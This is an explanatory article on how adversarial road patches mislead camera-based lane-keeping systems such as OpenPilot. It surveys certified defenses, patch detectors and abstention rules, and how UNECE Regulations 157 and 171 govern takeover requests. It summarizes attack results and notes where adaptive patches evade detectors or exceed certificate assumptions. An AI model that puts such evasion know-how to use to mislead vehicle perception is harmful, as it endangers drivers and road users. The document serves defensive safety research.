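# Abstention and takeover requests when lane perception cannot be certified

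## How a road patch misleads lane keeping, and who must then steer

A lane-keeping system steers a car continuously to keep it in its lane. Tesla, General Motors, Honda, Toyota and Volvo all sell cars with such a system, often called automated lane centering. The system steers by a lane estimate, which is its current estimate of the lane's position and curve, based mainly on images from a front camera. A road patch is a marking or sticker on the road designed to make this estimate wrong, so that the car steers out of its lane without the system detecting a fault.

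One safeguard is abstention, which means the system does not steer by its current lane estimate. It might abstain because it lacks a certificate, which is a proof that no patch up to a stated size could have changed the output, or that none could have done so without raising an alarm. It might also abstain because a patch detector, which provides no such proof, has flagged something on the road. The car is still moving at full speed, so something other than the current estimate has to guide it, often within about a second.

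### From camera frame to steering wheel

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2021) was the first systematic study of how road patches affect a production lane-keeping system. It tested OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance program from comma.ai that owners add to an ordinary car by mounting a camera device inside it. OpenPilot's design was typical of the field at the time.

Each camera frame first goes through lane detection. Software crops the frame to the stretch of road ahead, a neural network marks points along the left and right lane lines, and a fitting routine draws a smooth curve through each row of points. Lane lines change little from one frame to the next, so many networks also use information from earlier frames to steady the result. Path planning then simply sets the desired path midway between the two curves. A steering controller computes the angle that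 will bring the car onto that path, given the car's speed and physical limits, and the steering motor applies it in small increments.

On the cars that Sato and colleagues examined, the software sent a steering command every 10 milliseconds and could change the steering angle by at most 0.25° each time. It could send five commands before the next camera frame arrived, changing the angle by at most 1.25°. At 45 mph (72 km/h), a single corrupted frame could therefore shift the car sideways by no more than 0.3 mm.

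A road patch misleads lane keeping by staying in view over many frames. It bends the fitted lane lines to one side, the planned path bends with them, and the controller follows that path. The resulting turn changes the camera's view of the road from frame to frame, so the patch has to keep producing the false reading as the view changes. In a test with a real OpenPilot camera facing a printed model road at 1:12 scale, a patch changed the steering command from 0.9° to the right to 24.5° to the left. Path planning and steering control both worked correctly, but from incorrect lane lines.

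### How much room the car has

A car in the middle of its lane can move sideways by half the difference between the lane's width and its own before it touches the line. Sato and colleagues took a US highway lane of 3.6 m and a Toyota RAV4, which is about 2.1 m wide with its mirrors (2.13 m gives their exact figure):

(3.6 m − 2.13 m) / 2 = 0.735 m

For local roads they put the margin at 0.285 m, which corresponds to a lane of 2.7 m.

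Suppose a steering error pushes the car sideways with constant acceleration *a*. After time *t* the car has moved ½*at*², so it uses up a margin *d* at *t* = √(2*d*/*a*).

| Sideways acceleration | Highway, 0.735 m | Local road, 0.285 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 1.2 s | 0.75 s |
| 2 m/s² | 0.86 s | 0.53 s |
| 3 m/s² | 0.7 s | 0.44 s |

This assumes that the car starts centered and parallel to the lane, and that the acceleration reaches full strength immediately. In practice, the limit on steering changes makes the acceleration build up gradually, and a car that is already off-center has less room on one side.

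The times in the table overstate how long a person has to correct the error. When the car reaches the highway line, it is moving sideways at 1.2 m/s in the gentlest case and 2.1 m/s in the sharpest. An equal acceleration in the opposite direction can stop that motion by the line only if it starts by half the distance, which the car reaches after 0.86 s at 1 m/s² or 0.49 s at 3 m/s². By the same formula, for the car to take at least 2.5 s to reach the highway line, the sideways acceleration must stay below about 0.24 m/s², which is a very mild error.

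A system that abstains in a bend by letting the wheels straighten will also send the car out of its lane, even with no patch on the road, and the same arithmetic applies. The lane curves away from the car with an acceleration of *v*²/*R*, where *v* is the speed and *R* the radius of the bend. At 30 m/s (108 km/h) and a radius of 900 m, that is 1 m/s², and the car reaches the line in 1.2 s.

### The 2021 experiments

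Sato and colleagues used 40 ten-second clips of real driving in California, half on highways and half on local roads. They tried to push the car left and then right in each clip, for a total of 80 scenarios. They added the patches to the images digitally and computed the car's motion with a vehicle model. An attempt counted as a success if the car moved more than 0.735 m on a highway, or 0.285 m on a local road, within 2.5 s. Depending on how conspicuous the patch was, 97.5% to 100% of attempts succeeded, and the successful ones took an average of 0.886 to 0.903 s across both kinds of road.

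The 2.5 s represents an average driver's reaction time. It comes from a California handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 s to perceive a hazard and at least 0.75 s to act on it; other official guidance uses 3 s. These figures are for braking in ordinary driving. Sato and colleagues applied them to steering, arguing that a driver whose car steers itself is as passive at the wheel as other drivers are at the brake. That is plausible, but it is an assumption. The 2.5 s also differs from a measured takeover time, which runs from a takeover request to the driver's first deliberate input.

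In a follow-up, *Deployability Improvement, Stealthiness User Study, and Safety Impact Assessment on Real Vehicle* (2021), Sato, Shen and colleagues considered whether an odd-looking patch might alert drivers and so make them react faster. The patch begins to take effect about 1 s before the car leaves the lane. Moving the hands takes 0.75 s, so even an alerted driver would have 0.25 s to perceive the problem. Few drivers seem likely to be alerted anyway. The researchers showed 100 online participants still images of the approach to a patch, and fewer than 25% said they would take over even at the last image, 1 s before the car left the lane. At 2.5 s before, under 15% said they would take over for the less conspicuous patches, about the same share as for a patch with no pattern.

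They also tested a real car, but fed the false lane reading directly into the software instead of using a real patch. The car, a Toyota Camry running OpenPilot, drove at about 28 mph (45 km/h) past cardboard boxes just outside the lane. It hit the boxes in all 10 runs with the false reading and in none of the 10 runs without it. The lane-departure warning stayed silent because it relied on the same lane detection as the steering. An abstention rule that relies on the falsified estimate can fail in the same way. The forward-collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 s before impact, and the automatic emergency brake never engaged.

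The model-road test showed that a printed patch can distort the lane reading from a real camera, and the Camry test showed that a distorted reading can steer a real car out of its lane. Sato and colleagues never tested both steps together by driving a car over a patch, because they had no private test track and OpenPilot would not engage below 28 mph.

### What has changed since

The main experiments used the lane-detection network from OpenPilot 0.7.0, released in December 2019. OpenPilot has since dropped the structure that the patches exploited. In 2021 comma.ai began shipping driving models that steer without using lane lines, and in 2022 it made this the default. *openpilot 0.10* (2025) removed the last of the hand-written path optimizer from steering, including from the training process. The network in *openpilot 0.11* (2026) still predicts lane lines, but only for display. In such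 a system, the lane estimate is implicit in the path or curvature the network outputs, so any certificate would have to cover that output rather than a separate lane curve.

None of this shows that the newer software is immune, and the tests of it are indirect. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran version 0.9.7 in a simulator and altered the curvature that the network predicted whenever the car crossed the supposed patch. Without intervention, the car left its lane or hit a car alongside in every such run. They took the size of the error from earlier work, including the 2021 study, so their runs show what happens if a patch misleads the newer software but don't test whether a patch would mislead it.

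Chen and colleagues add a test of the driver's part, simulating drivers who steered back or braked after a fixed delay. The share of accidents they prevented fell unevenly as the delay grew, from 77.5% at 1.0 s to 48.3% at 2.5 s, 52.5% at 3.0 s and 40% at 3.5 s. Every scenario included a slower car ahead, and braking for it probably explains some of the slower drivers' success. Still, drivers with a 2.5 s delay sometimes reacted in time, although a simple comparison with the 0.9 s of the earlier experiments would suggest they were always too late.

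Physical testing on newer software has used light instead of a road patch. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes bright patterns cast on the road that misled OpenPilot 0.9.5 in simulation and on a model road, and then caused a real Honda Civic to steer into cardboard barriers. On the model road, magnets moved the camera device, so that test shows a false lane reading but not a steering error. The Civic did steer wrongly, but in a mock lane only 1.6 m wide, less than half the width of a highway lane. In a separate test with simulated driving videos, 83.6% of participants failed to notice the pattern.

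Lane estimates also go wrong without an attacker. In simulations for *LanEvil* (2024), ordinary road damage could push OpenPilot more than 0.285 m sideways within 2.5 s in 92.31% of frames. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, tested lane detectors on 14 kinds of misleading scenery, such as shadows, reflections and tire marks. Accuracy fell by 5.27% on average, and shadows reduced it most. In simulated drives with OpenPilot, some errors led to accidents. A system that abstains whenever its estimate is doubtful will therefore have reason to abstain on ordinary roads.

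Two other results suggest that fooling a network does not always send the car off the road. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which attacks that caused more than 70% misdetection could still fail to affect the complete driving system, once tracking, planning and control had processed the detections. In *Off the Rails* (2026), patches aimed at planners that turn sensor data into a driving path in one step caused mainly frontal collisions, and never drove the car off the road or into the wrong direction of travel. Those were research planners tested on a benchmark of recorded drives, so the result is weak evidence about any lane-keeping product, but it does suggest that the typical failure may change as perception and planning merge.

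### Who has to act

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides the standard vocabulary for dividing the work between driver and car. It defines levels from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The two that matter most here differ in practice in who must act when the system can no longer continue.

With a Level 2 system such as OpenPilot, the driver must correct the steering immediately if a road patch causes an error. The car may steer, brake and accelerate, but PAVE (2026), a public-education campaign on automated vehicles, tells drivers in a handout, "You must constantly supervise". Under the standard, the person at the wheel is driving the whole time, hands on or off, and must correct a steering error whether or not the system has detected it.

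At Level 3 the system performs the entire driving task while it is engaged, and the driver may look away. The driver must take over when the system requests it, but a driver who has been reading cannot be expected to steer within a second, so the system has to keep the car safe in the meantime. Abstention is harder here than at Level 2 because the system must keep driving just after rejecting the lane estimate it was using.

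A system that abstains has three responses available, alone or in sequence:

- A hold is steering for a short time by the last lane estimate the system trusted.
- A minimal-risk maneuver is an automatic maneuver that brings the car to a stop with as little risk as the situation allows.
- A takeover request is a signal asking the driver to resume control; UN Regulation 157, an international approval rule for automated lane keeping, calls it a transition demand.

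Some early evidence suggests that a car drifts less under attack when its lane-keeping system relies less on uncertain estimates. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021) reports simulations in which a road patch made the original OpenPilot stray 0.8 to 1.2 m, beyond the highway margin, while a version that accounted for the network's own uncertainty strayed 0.1 to 0.4 m. The smaller drift matters most when the system asks the driver to take over. The driver's time budget is the time between that request and the moment the system can no longer steer safely, so it is zero if the system stops steering as soon as it abstains.

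## Deciding that the lane estimate cannot be trusted

A missing certificate, an alarm from a patch detector, or a drop in the lane-detection network's confidence can trigger abstention. Of these signals, only certificates rest on a proof. A valid certificate rules out interference by any patch up to the assumed size, but a missing certificate does not show that a patch is present.

### What certificates guarantee

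*CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) defines the possible guarantees for image classifiers, and the definitions carry over to lane estimates. Let A(*x*) be the set of all images an attacker could make from a clean image *x* with one patch of the permitted size, whatever its content and position. The system produces an output *g* and a warning *v* that is either on or off.

- Certified recovery: *g*(*x′*) = *g*(*x*) for every *x′* in A(*x*). No permitted patch can change the output.
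- Certified detection: for every *x′* in A(*x*), if *g*(*x′*) ≠ *g*(*x*), then *v*(*x′*) is on. A patch may change the output, but never silently.
- Unwavering certification: for every *x′* in A(*x*), *g*(*x′*) = *g*(*x*) and *v*(*x′*) is off. A patch can neither change the output nor set off the warning.

Certified detection stops an attacker from changing the lane estimate unnoticed, but a patch can still trigger the warning and force the system to abstain. Unwavering certification prevents that too. CrossCert achieves it for some images by running two recovery methods of different design, using the first method's output and warning when the two disagree. If both methods have a recovery certificate for the clean image and give it the same label, no permitted patch can change either label, so none can trigger the warning. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, up to 44.68%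 of images met this standard.

Adding a standard detection alarm to a recovery method would not have worked. The alarm compares the labels assigned to copies of the image with different parts hidden, and it goes off when they differ. Recovery has to make corrections in these same cases, so the alarm goes off even when the corrected label is right.

### Demasked Smoothing

Lane detection often begins with semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel, for example as road or building, rather than giving the whole image one label as a classifier does. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) presented Demasked Smoothing, the first certified defense against patches for this task. It works with any existing segmentation network, without retraining.

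In recovery mode, the best-performing version goes through these steps:

1. Divide the image into vertical columns, each as wide as the largest patch the guarantee should cover.
2. Make five copies. Each copy shows every fifth column and hides the rest, so every column is visible in exactly one copy.
3. Fill in the hidden parts of each copy with an inpainting network, which reconstructs a plausible scene from what remains visible.
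4. Run the segmentation network on all five reconstructed copies.
5. Give each pixel the label that most copies assign to it, and certify the pixel if all five agree.

The proof is to count the votes a patch can change. A patch no wider than a column can touch at most two neighboring columns, and these are visible in two different copies, so the patch can change at most two of the five votes. If all five copies labeled a pixel "road" without the patch, at least three still do with it, and "road" still wins. In general, if a patch can affect *T* copies, the method needs at least 2*T* + 1 copies in total.

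Detection mode keeps the network's original output and adds a verification map. Here each copy hides only one wide column, and the hidden columns overlap enough that at least one of them completely covers any permitted patch. For a patch 100 pixels wide in an image 1,000 pixels wide, nine copies are enough if each hides 200 pixels and the hidden column moves by 101 pixels from one copy to the next. A pixel passes if the original segmentation and all the copies give it the same label, and otherwise it raises an alert. If a pixel passes in both the clean and the patched image, the patch cannot have changed its label, because the copy that hides the patch is identical in the two cases and the original label matches that copy's label both times.

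Yatsura and colleagues tested the method on general scenes rather than recorded drives, using ADE20K (2,000 validation images, 150 classes) and COCO-Stuff-10K (1,000 images, 171 classes). The shares below are the percentages of pixels that were both certified and correctly labeled, with BEiT-B as the segmentation network on ADE20K and PSPNet on COCO-Stuff-10K. BEiT-L, a larger version of BEiT-B, did slightly better on ADE20K, with 65.4% in detection and 47.8% in recovery.

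| Mode and patch size | ADE20K | COCO-Stuff-10K |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, 1% of the image | 63.6% | 47.1% |
| Recovery, 0.5% of the image | 46.2% | 29.5% |

Recovery also makes the segmentation worse, because every label comes from copies that are mostly reconstructed. On ADE20K, the average overlap between predicted and true regions fell from 53.1% for the original network to 24.9%. Large classes such as road and sky held up better, with an average overall recall of 60.8%, of which 41.3% was certified. The certified share depends heavily on the inpainting. Filling the hidden columns with black instead reduced it from 62.9% to 21.2% in detection mode on a sample of 200 images.

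### Using a certificate while driving

A laboratory test starts from an image known to be clean, but a car has only its latest camera frame, which may already contain a patch. Yatsura and colleagues show that recovery certificates still work. If the clean frame and the camera frame differ by a single patch, a certificate computed on the camera frame also covers the clean one, because it covers every image within one patch of the camera frame. So if all five copies give a pixel the same label, the method would have given it that label without the patch.

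Certified detection offers no such assurance for a single frame, because its proof also requires the clean image to pass. Suppose the copy that hides the patch mislabels a pixel. Without the patch, this pixel would have raised an alert. A patch can remove the alert by making the original segmentation and the other copies give the same wrong label. A verification map with no alerts is therefore useful evidence, but it does not certify the frame.

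A failed certificate is even weaker evidence of an attack. On clean ADE20K images, about 20% of pixels were labeled correctly but still raised an alert in detection mode. Hiding part of a scene makes some labels uncertain even if nobody has tampered with it. A rule that abstained whenever any pixel raised an alert would probably abstain on almost every frame.

A real patch can also remove the certificate while leaving the recovered label correct. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that earlier recovery methods based on masking can never certify an image in which a patch has changed the underlying network's label. Their method uses up to four masks at once and certifies some of these images. On ImageNet, it correctly labeled and certified 35.1% of the images on which a patch covering about 0.5% of the area had fooled the network, and 24.8% for a patch covering about 2%. PatchCURE,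 an earlier method, certified none in either case. For segmentation, Yatsura and colleagues estimated how often a certificate would remain by requiring protection against two patches at once. With patches of only 0.1% of the image, 42.0% of pixels on ADE20K met this requirement.

A valid certificate shows only that a patch did not change the lane estimate, not that the estimate is correct. If a shadow or tar seam misleads all five copies in the same way, the wrong lane still receives a certificate.

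The guarantee also no longer holds once the patch exceeds the assumed size in the image, which happens as the car approaches it. A patch covering 1% of an image takes up roughly a tenth of its width. A camera with a 60° field of view sees a scene about 1.15 times as wide as its distance from the camera. A patch as wide as a 3.6 m lane therefore fills a tenth of the image width at 31 m, and any part of it closer than that is too wide for the certificate. At 30 m/s, the car covers those 31 m in about a second.

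A certificate that assumes a larger patch solves this only up to a point. Recovery with five copies needs at least five columns, so it cannot cover a patch wider than a quarter of the image. The lane-wide patch reaches that width at 12.5 m. Detection can use wider masks, but then each copy hides more of the road. Several small patches can also break the guarantee if the certificate assumes only one.

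Many lane networks also use earlier frames, so hiding a patch in the current frame does not remove the patch's influence. Each copy of the network would need its own memory and its own mask, applied to every frame it still uses.

### Certified results from 2025 and 2026

The fastest recent result for certified segmentation covers a different kind of attack. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) describes a network whose output can change only by a limited amount when its input changes. One run gives both the segmentation and the certificate. On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, the network certified 81.8% of pixels as correct in about 0.1 s per 1,024 × 1,024 image.

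The older approach, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image and compares the results. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes how it abstains on a pixel, leaving it unlabeled, if the pixel's most common label appears in less than a set share of the copies. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) lists these unlabeled pixels as a key limitation. In the comparison by Massena and colleagues, smoothing reached 83.1% but took about 62 s per image.

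Both percentages apply to faint changes spread over the image, with a total size of at most 0.1. This size is the square root of the sum of all squared changes, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. A patch covering 1% of such an image contains about 10,500 pixels. Changing one color value in each pixel by just 0.01 gives a total size of √10,500 × 0.01 ≈ 1.0, ten times the limit, so the certificate gives no protection against a visible road patch.

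Recent work on patches has mostly concerned classifiers. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses one round of masks where PatchCleanser, the leading earlier method, used two. The number of network runs therefore grows in proportion to the number of masks instead of its square, and the share of images certified rose by up to 13.4 percentage points. The method assumes that the patch size is known. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applies this line of work to traffic signs. None of these methods certifies a lane estimate against a patch.

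They would also have to run much faster, since a system running at 20 frames a second has 0.05 s per frame. The times for Demasked Smoothing and MRCert below come from dividing the reported total by the number of images.

| Method | Output certified | Attack covered | Time per image | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demasked Smoothing, recovery | Pixel labels | Patch | 2.2 s | Five V100 GPUs |
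| Demasked Smoothing, detection | Pixel labels | Patch | 3.6 s | Five V100 GPUs |
| Massena and colleagues | Pixel labels | Faint noise | 0.1 s | One A100 GPU |
| MRCert | One label per image | Patch | 2.4 s | One RTX 3090 GPU |

Demasked Smoothing is 40 to 70 times too slow for this frame rate, even with five data-center GPUs. Newer hardware and smaller networks would narrow the gap, and the copies can run in parallel. For now, a car that abstained whenever a patch certificate wasn't ready in time would never steer by its camera.

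### Patch detectors and the network's own confidence

A patch detector avoids much of this overhead because it does not provide a proof. It looks for features that known patches share, such as unusual texture, or learns from examples what patches look like. Its output indicates only whether something resembles a patch.

This allows an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defense and designs the patch to evade it. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defenses for networks that find pedestrians and found that adaptive attacks could substantially bypass many of them. The fastest defense, SAC, took 44 ms per image, but adaptive attacks easily bypassed it. PAD resisted them much better but took about 30 s. In tests with printed patches, PAD also tended to mistake people for patches.

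Natural-looking patches were harder to find as well. Against one such attack, SAC left the accuracy of pedestrian detection essentially unchanged, at 73.5%. These patches also did less harm to begin with than one of the more conspicuous attacks, which had reduced accuracy to 36.6%. An attacker may therefore have to accept a weaker attack to evade the detector. Still, a detector trained on colorful printed patterns seems most likely to miss patches made to look like dirt or road repairs.

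A drop in the network's confidence is the signal that requires the least extra computation, because the network already computes its confidence. Confidence fell when patches misled OpenPilot in simulation, but glare, rain and worn paint also lower it, and an attacker can design a patch that keeps it high. Xu, Ju and Wagner (2021), in *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack*, found that small changes across the whole image could create false lanes that matched the attacker's target more closely than the network's ordinary output matched real lanes, so the output for a false lane may look entirely normal.

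### The lane check of 2021

Xu and colleagues therefore used a second, much smaller network to classify each detected lane line as real or fake. Because this network takes the lines themselves as input, it can work with any lane detector that outputs lines.

The check first fits a smooth curve to the points of a detected line. It then takes a narrow strip of the camera image along this curve and straightens it, which removes the effects of perspective and bends in the road. If the line is real, a painted marking runs down the middle of the strip, whereas a fake line tends to drift off the marking onto bare asphalt. The strip is classified by a three-layer network trained on real lines and on artificial ones that start on a real line and veer away with distance.

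They tested the check on highway images from the TuSimple dataset, using a lane detector called LaneNet. For the adaptive attacks, they first created a false lane and then altered the strip to deceive the checker. Stricter settings caught more of these attacks but rejected more real lines:

| Real lines rejected | Road patches missed | Whole-image attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9% | 49.6% |
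| 2% | 5.6% | 21.0% |
| 5% | 2.0% | 8.2% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 4.8% |

The check caught 98% of road patches while rejecting about 5% of real lines. It slowed the system only from 29.8 to 27 frames a second, so it is fast enough for a car, unlike the patch certificates.

The 98% figure is probably too optimistic against a determined attacker. The researchers ran the adaptive attack in two separate stages because the straightening step prevented them from optimizing both together, and they left a combined attack to future work. Their patches were about 0.9 m square, much smaller than the lane-covering patches of the 2021 OpenPilot study, and changed the segmentation only nearby. To keep the test stable, the researchers took the strip along the attacker's intended false lane, even where the patch had failed to produce it. The result shows that the checker can recognize a badly misplaced line, but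 it is weaker evidence that the checker would catch a large patch that bends a line gradually and supplies convincing false paint along the way.

### From pixels to one verdict on the lane

The share of certified pixels is a poor guide to whether the system can steer, because most of an image has little to do with the lane. A frame could have 95% of its pixels certified while the few that show where the road bends remain uncertified. The method of Massena and colleagues can certify a chosen group of pixels during driving, without the correct labels, by calculating how many in the group could change. A lane-keeping system would need to do the same for patches.

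Which pixels to choose depends on how an error in the lane estimate turns into a steering error. Suppose the controller aims for the point the car will reach in 1.5 s. If a patch shifts this point sideways by a distance *e*, the car has to accelerate sideways by about 2*e*/1.5² to reach it. For the car to take at least 2.5 s to leave a highway lane, the unwanted acceleration must stay below 0.24 m/s², so the largest acceptable error is

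*e* = ½ × 0.24 m/s² × (1.5 s)² = 0.27 m.

At 30 m/s, the target point is 45 m ahead. In an image 1,000 pixels wide with a 60° field of view, 0.27 m spans only about five pixels at that distance, compared with 23 at 10 m. A few uncertified pixels far up the road can therefore matter more than many near the car, though the system still needs the near pixels to determine the car's current position in the lane.

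The system can decide whether to trust its lane estimate by assuming the worst about every uncertified pixel. In each row of the image, certified road pixels to the left and right of a lane line limit where the line can be. The system then calculates the leftmost and rightmost paths that fit within these limits. If both stay within 0.27 m of the planned path at the target point, it can steer. Otherwise, it abstains. An error in only one of the two lines shifts the estimated middle of the lane by half as much, so when one line is well certified, the system can tolerate more uncertainty about the other.

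Thin lines make this difficult. A painted line 15 cm wide is about three pixels across at 45 m, and a patch can cover it completely. Yatsura and colleagues point out that no method can reliably recover an object once a patch hides it. The system would have to infer the hidden part of the line from certified stretches before and after it, which works on a straight road but can miss the start of a bend.

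For newer versions of OpenPilot, which steer without lane lines, the counting argument could apply to the steering output instead. The system would estimate the road's curvature from each of five masked copies and use the median. A patch that affects at most two copies cannot move the median outside the range of the five values, so a narrow range limits the possible error. The limit is strict, however. At 30 m/s, an unwanted acceleration of 0.24 m/s² corresponds to a curvature difference of 0.24/30² = 0.00027 per meter, the difference between a straight road and a bend with a radius of 3,750 m. Copies that each show only a fifth of the scene may rarely agree that closely, even without a patch.

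### How long to wait before abstaining

A system that checks each frame must also decide how many bad frames justify abstention. The simulated car in *AdROD* (2026), a study of attacks on object detection, processes 20 frames a second, or 72,000 an hour. A test that wrongly rejects 0.1% of them would give 72 false alarms an hour. The 2021 lane check, set to reject 5% of real lines, would give 3,600 an hour for each line.

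A persistence rule reduces the number of false alarms by waiting for repeated evidence. The simplest version requires several bad frames in a row. If errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame would produce three false alarms in a row about 72,000 × 0.001³ = 0.00007 times an hour, or once in 14,000 hours of driving. The third frame comes 0.1 s after the first, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 3 m.

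The delay grows if the test catches the patch in only some of the frames. With a 90% chance of detection in each frame, three detections in a row take 3.7 frames on average, or about 0.19 s. With a 50% chance, they take 14 frames, or 0.7 s. The successful attacks on OpenPilot took about 0.9 s on average to push the car out of its lane, so a test with a 50% chance would leave almost no time to respond.

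A cumulative sum handles intermittent evidence better than a rule that requires three bad frames in a row. The system keeps a running score *S*, adds 0.5 for a bad frame, subtracts 0.5 for a good one, and never lets the score fall below zero. It abstains when the score reaches 2, so four bad frames in a row are enough. If a patch triggers the test in two frames out of every three, the three-in-a-row rule never responds, while the cumulative sum reaches 2 at the eighth frame, 0.35 s after the first. The system can also add more to the score when a frame is more suspicious.

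Neither rule solves the main problem, which is that errors on a real road are not independent. A dark road repair might set off the test from 40 m away until the car is 5 m from it, which at 30 m/s lasts 1.2 s, or 23 frames. The 72 false alarms in an hour could come from about three such repairs, and requiring three frames in a row would remove none of them. Waiting longer than 23 frames would remove them, but by then a typical successful attack would already have pushed the car out of its lane. No waiting time can separate repairs from patches if the test responds equally to both.

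A per-frame false-alarm rate is therefore of little use without the number of separate false-alarm incidents per hour, measured on long recordings of ordinary driving. Even three an hour would far outnumber real attacks. If an attack occurred once in 10,000 hours of driving, the system would abstain by mistake 30,000 times for each attack. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of abstaining, which are much less serious for a brief hold than for a stop on a highway.

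The waiting time also affects which lane estimate the system can fall back on. By the time the rule confirms an alarm, the system has already steered using several doubtful frames. The last trusted estimate must predate the first of these, so it is at least 0.1 s old when a three-frame hold begins.

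## What vehicle approval rules require when the system gives up

Approval rules limit what a system can do after it abstains. In countries that apply the vehicle regulations of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), a manufacturer must get each type of car approved before selling it. Some of these countries, including Japan, are outside Europe. Two of the regulations cover lane keeping. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the rules for Level 3 systems, and its *UN Regulation No. 171* (2024) sets those for Level 2.

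Both regulations sort problems into categories, such as events, failures and system boundaries, and the category determines whether the system must keep steering, hand over control or stop. A lane estimate without a certificate doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories.

### Level 3: steering for ten seconds or more

Regulation 157 classes missing lane markings, like roadworks and bad weather, as an unplanned event (paragraph 2.5). The system must issue a takeover request as soon as it detects one (5.4.2.2). For a planned event, such as a highway exit, it must issue the request early enough for the car to stop beforehand even if the driver never responds (5.4.2.1).

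From then on, the sequence is:

- At 0 s, the system gives a visual signal together with a sound or vibration (6.4.1). If the driver is using one of the car's displays for something other than driving, that activity stops (6.1.4).
- By 4 s at the latest, the system must escalate the request and add a vibration or other physical warning, unless the car is stationary (5.4.3.2, 6.4.1).
- From 10 s, the system must start a minimal-risk maneuver if the driver has not taken over. It cannot start earlier, except after a severe failure (5.4.4.1). The paragraph sets no latest time.
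- During the maneuver, the system switches on the hazard lights and aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s² until the car stops (5.5.1, 5.5.2).

The system must keep operating while it waits for the driver (5.4.3), which includes keeping the car in its lane (5.2.1). It may slow down but generally may not stop. At 30 m/s, a car that keeps its speed travels 300 m during the ten-second wait, and braking to a stop at 4 m/s² takes another 7.5 s. If the driver does not respond, the system must therefore steer for at least 17.5 s after abstaining.

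A takeover request ends only when the driver switches the system off or takes over, or when the minimal-risk maneuver starts (5.4.4). The system therefore cannot withdraw a false alarm, even if the certificate returns after half a second. The three road repairs an hour in the earlier example would force the driver to take over three times an hour.

The system must request a takeover as soon as it detects a problem, even if the problem might pass within a few seconds. A manufacturer could reasonably argue that detection happens only when a persistence rule has confirmed the problem, since a single bad frame is weak evidence. That would justify a delay of 0.1 s or 0.35 s, but hardly a silent hold of several seconds, because a system in a hold has already stopped relying on its lane estimate.

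When a Level 3 system switches off, the car may not automatically switch to a Level 2 system or any other function that steers continuously (6.2.6). It may only provide corrective steering that fades as the driver gets used to steering again.

After any minimal-risk maneuver, the driver cannot reactivate the system until the next engine start (5.5.5), so an attacker who triggers one can disable the system for the rest of the trip. This applies even if the driver takes over before the car stops. If the maneuver starts 10 s after the takeover request, only a driver who responds before then can switch the system back on without restarting the engine.

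### Level 2: handing back in a controllable way

At Level 2 the driver is responsible for the car throughout, so the rules deal mainly with how assistance ends. Regulation 171 defines a system boundary as a measurable limit or condition that the manufacturer sets for the system's operation (2.5). If the system detects that it has exceeded a boundary, it must switch to stand-by, where it produces no steering output, and notify the driver immediately (5.3.5.1). It must also end its assistance in a way the driver can control.

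The manufacturer has to prevent rapid switching between active steering and stand-by (5.3.5.1.1). Certificates could cause such switching because they could be gained or lost with every camera frame. One solution is to use different limits for stopping and resuming. The system could abstain when the possible error at the target point exceeds the 0.27 m derived earlier, and resume only after the possible error has stayed well below that for several seconds.

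After a failure, such as a blocked or misaligned sensor, the system must gradually reduce assistance if that is safe (5.4.2). If the failure affects the whole system, the system then switches off (5.4.2.1).

The car stops automatically only if the driver appears to be unavailable after a series of warnings (5.3.7.3), so a system boundary or failure does not trigger a stop by itself. If the driver looks away, the first warning must come within 5 s, a stronger one within another 3 s, and the start of the stop within another 10 s, or 18 s in total (5.5.4.2.6). The system may skip stages, so when it abstains it could go straight to a direct control alert. This alert is an instruction to resume steering immediately and is the closest Level 2 equivalent of a Level 3 takeover request.

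Throughout, the driver must be able to control the effects of the system's actions, allowing for reaction time (5.3.6.1). The numerical limits on steering don't ensure this if the lane estimate is false. In general, the system may accelerate the car sideways by no more than 3 m/s² (5.3.7.1.2), and this acceleration may change by no more than 5 m/s³ on average over half a second (5.3.7.1.2.1). If it rises steadily at that rate, it reaches 3 m/s² after 0.6 s, when the car has moved

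5 × 0.6³ / 6 = 0.18 m.

The car then uses up the highway margin of 0.735 m after about 0.98 s in total, and the local-road margin of 0.285 m after 0.7 s. A system can therefore obey both limits and still leave its lane well before a driver with a 2.5 s reaction time responds. To meet the controllability rule, the manufacturer would have to make the system abstain earlier or steer more gently. The regulation lists limiting the steering output as one strategy (5.3.6.2).

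### Which category an uncertified estimate belongs to

The regulations leave this question open, so the readings below are interpretation.

For a Level 3 system, a failure to certify lane perception seems to fit best as an "unplanned event", defined as a situation that is unknown in advance but very likely to happen. As with missing lane markings, the equipment works but the system cannot establish where the lane is. The definition suits ordinary certification problems better than attacks, because shadows, glare and road repairs that prevent certification are common, while deliberate road patches are rare.

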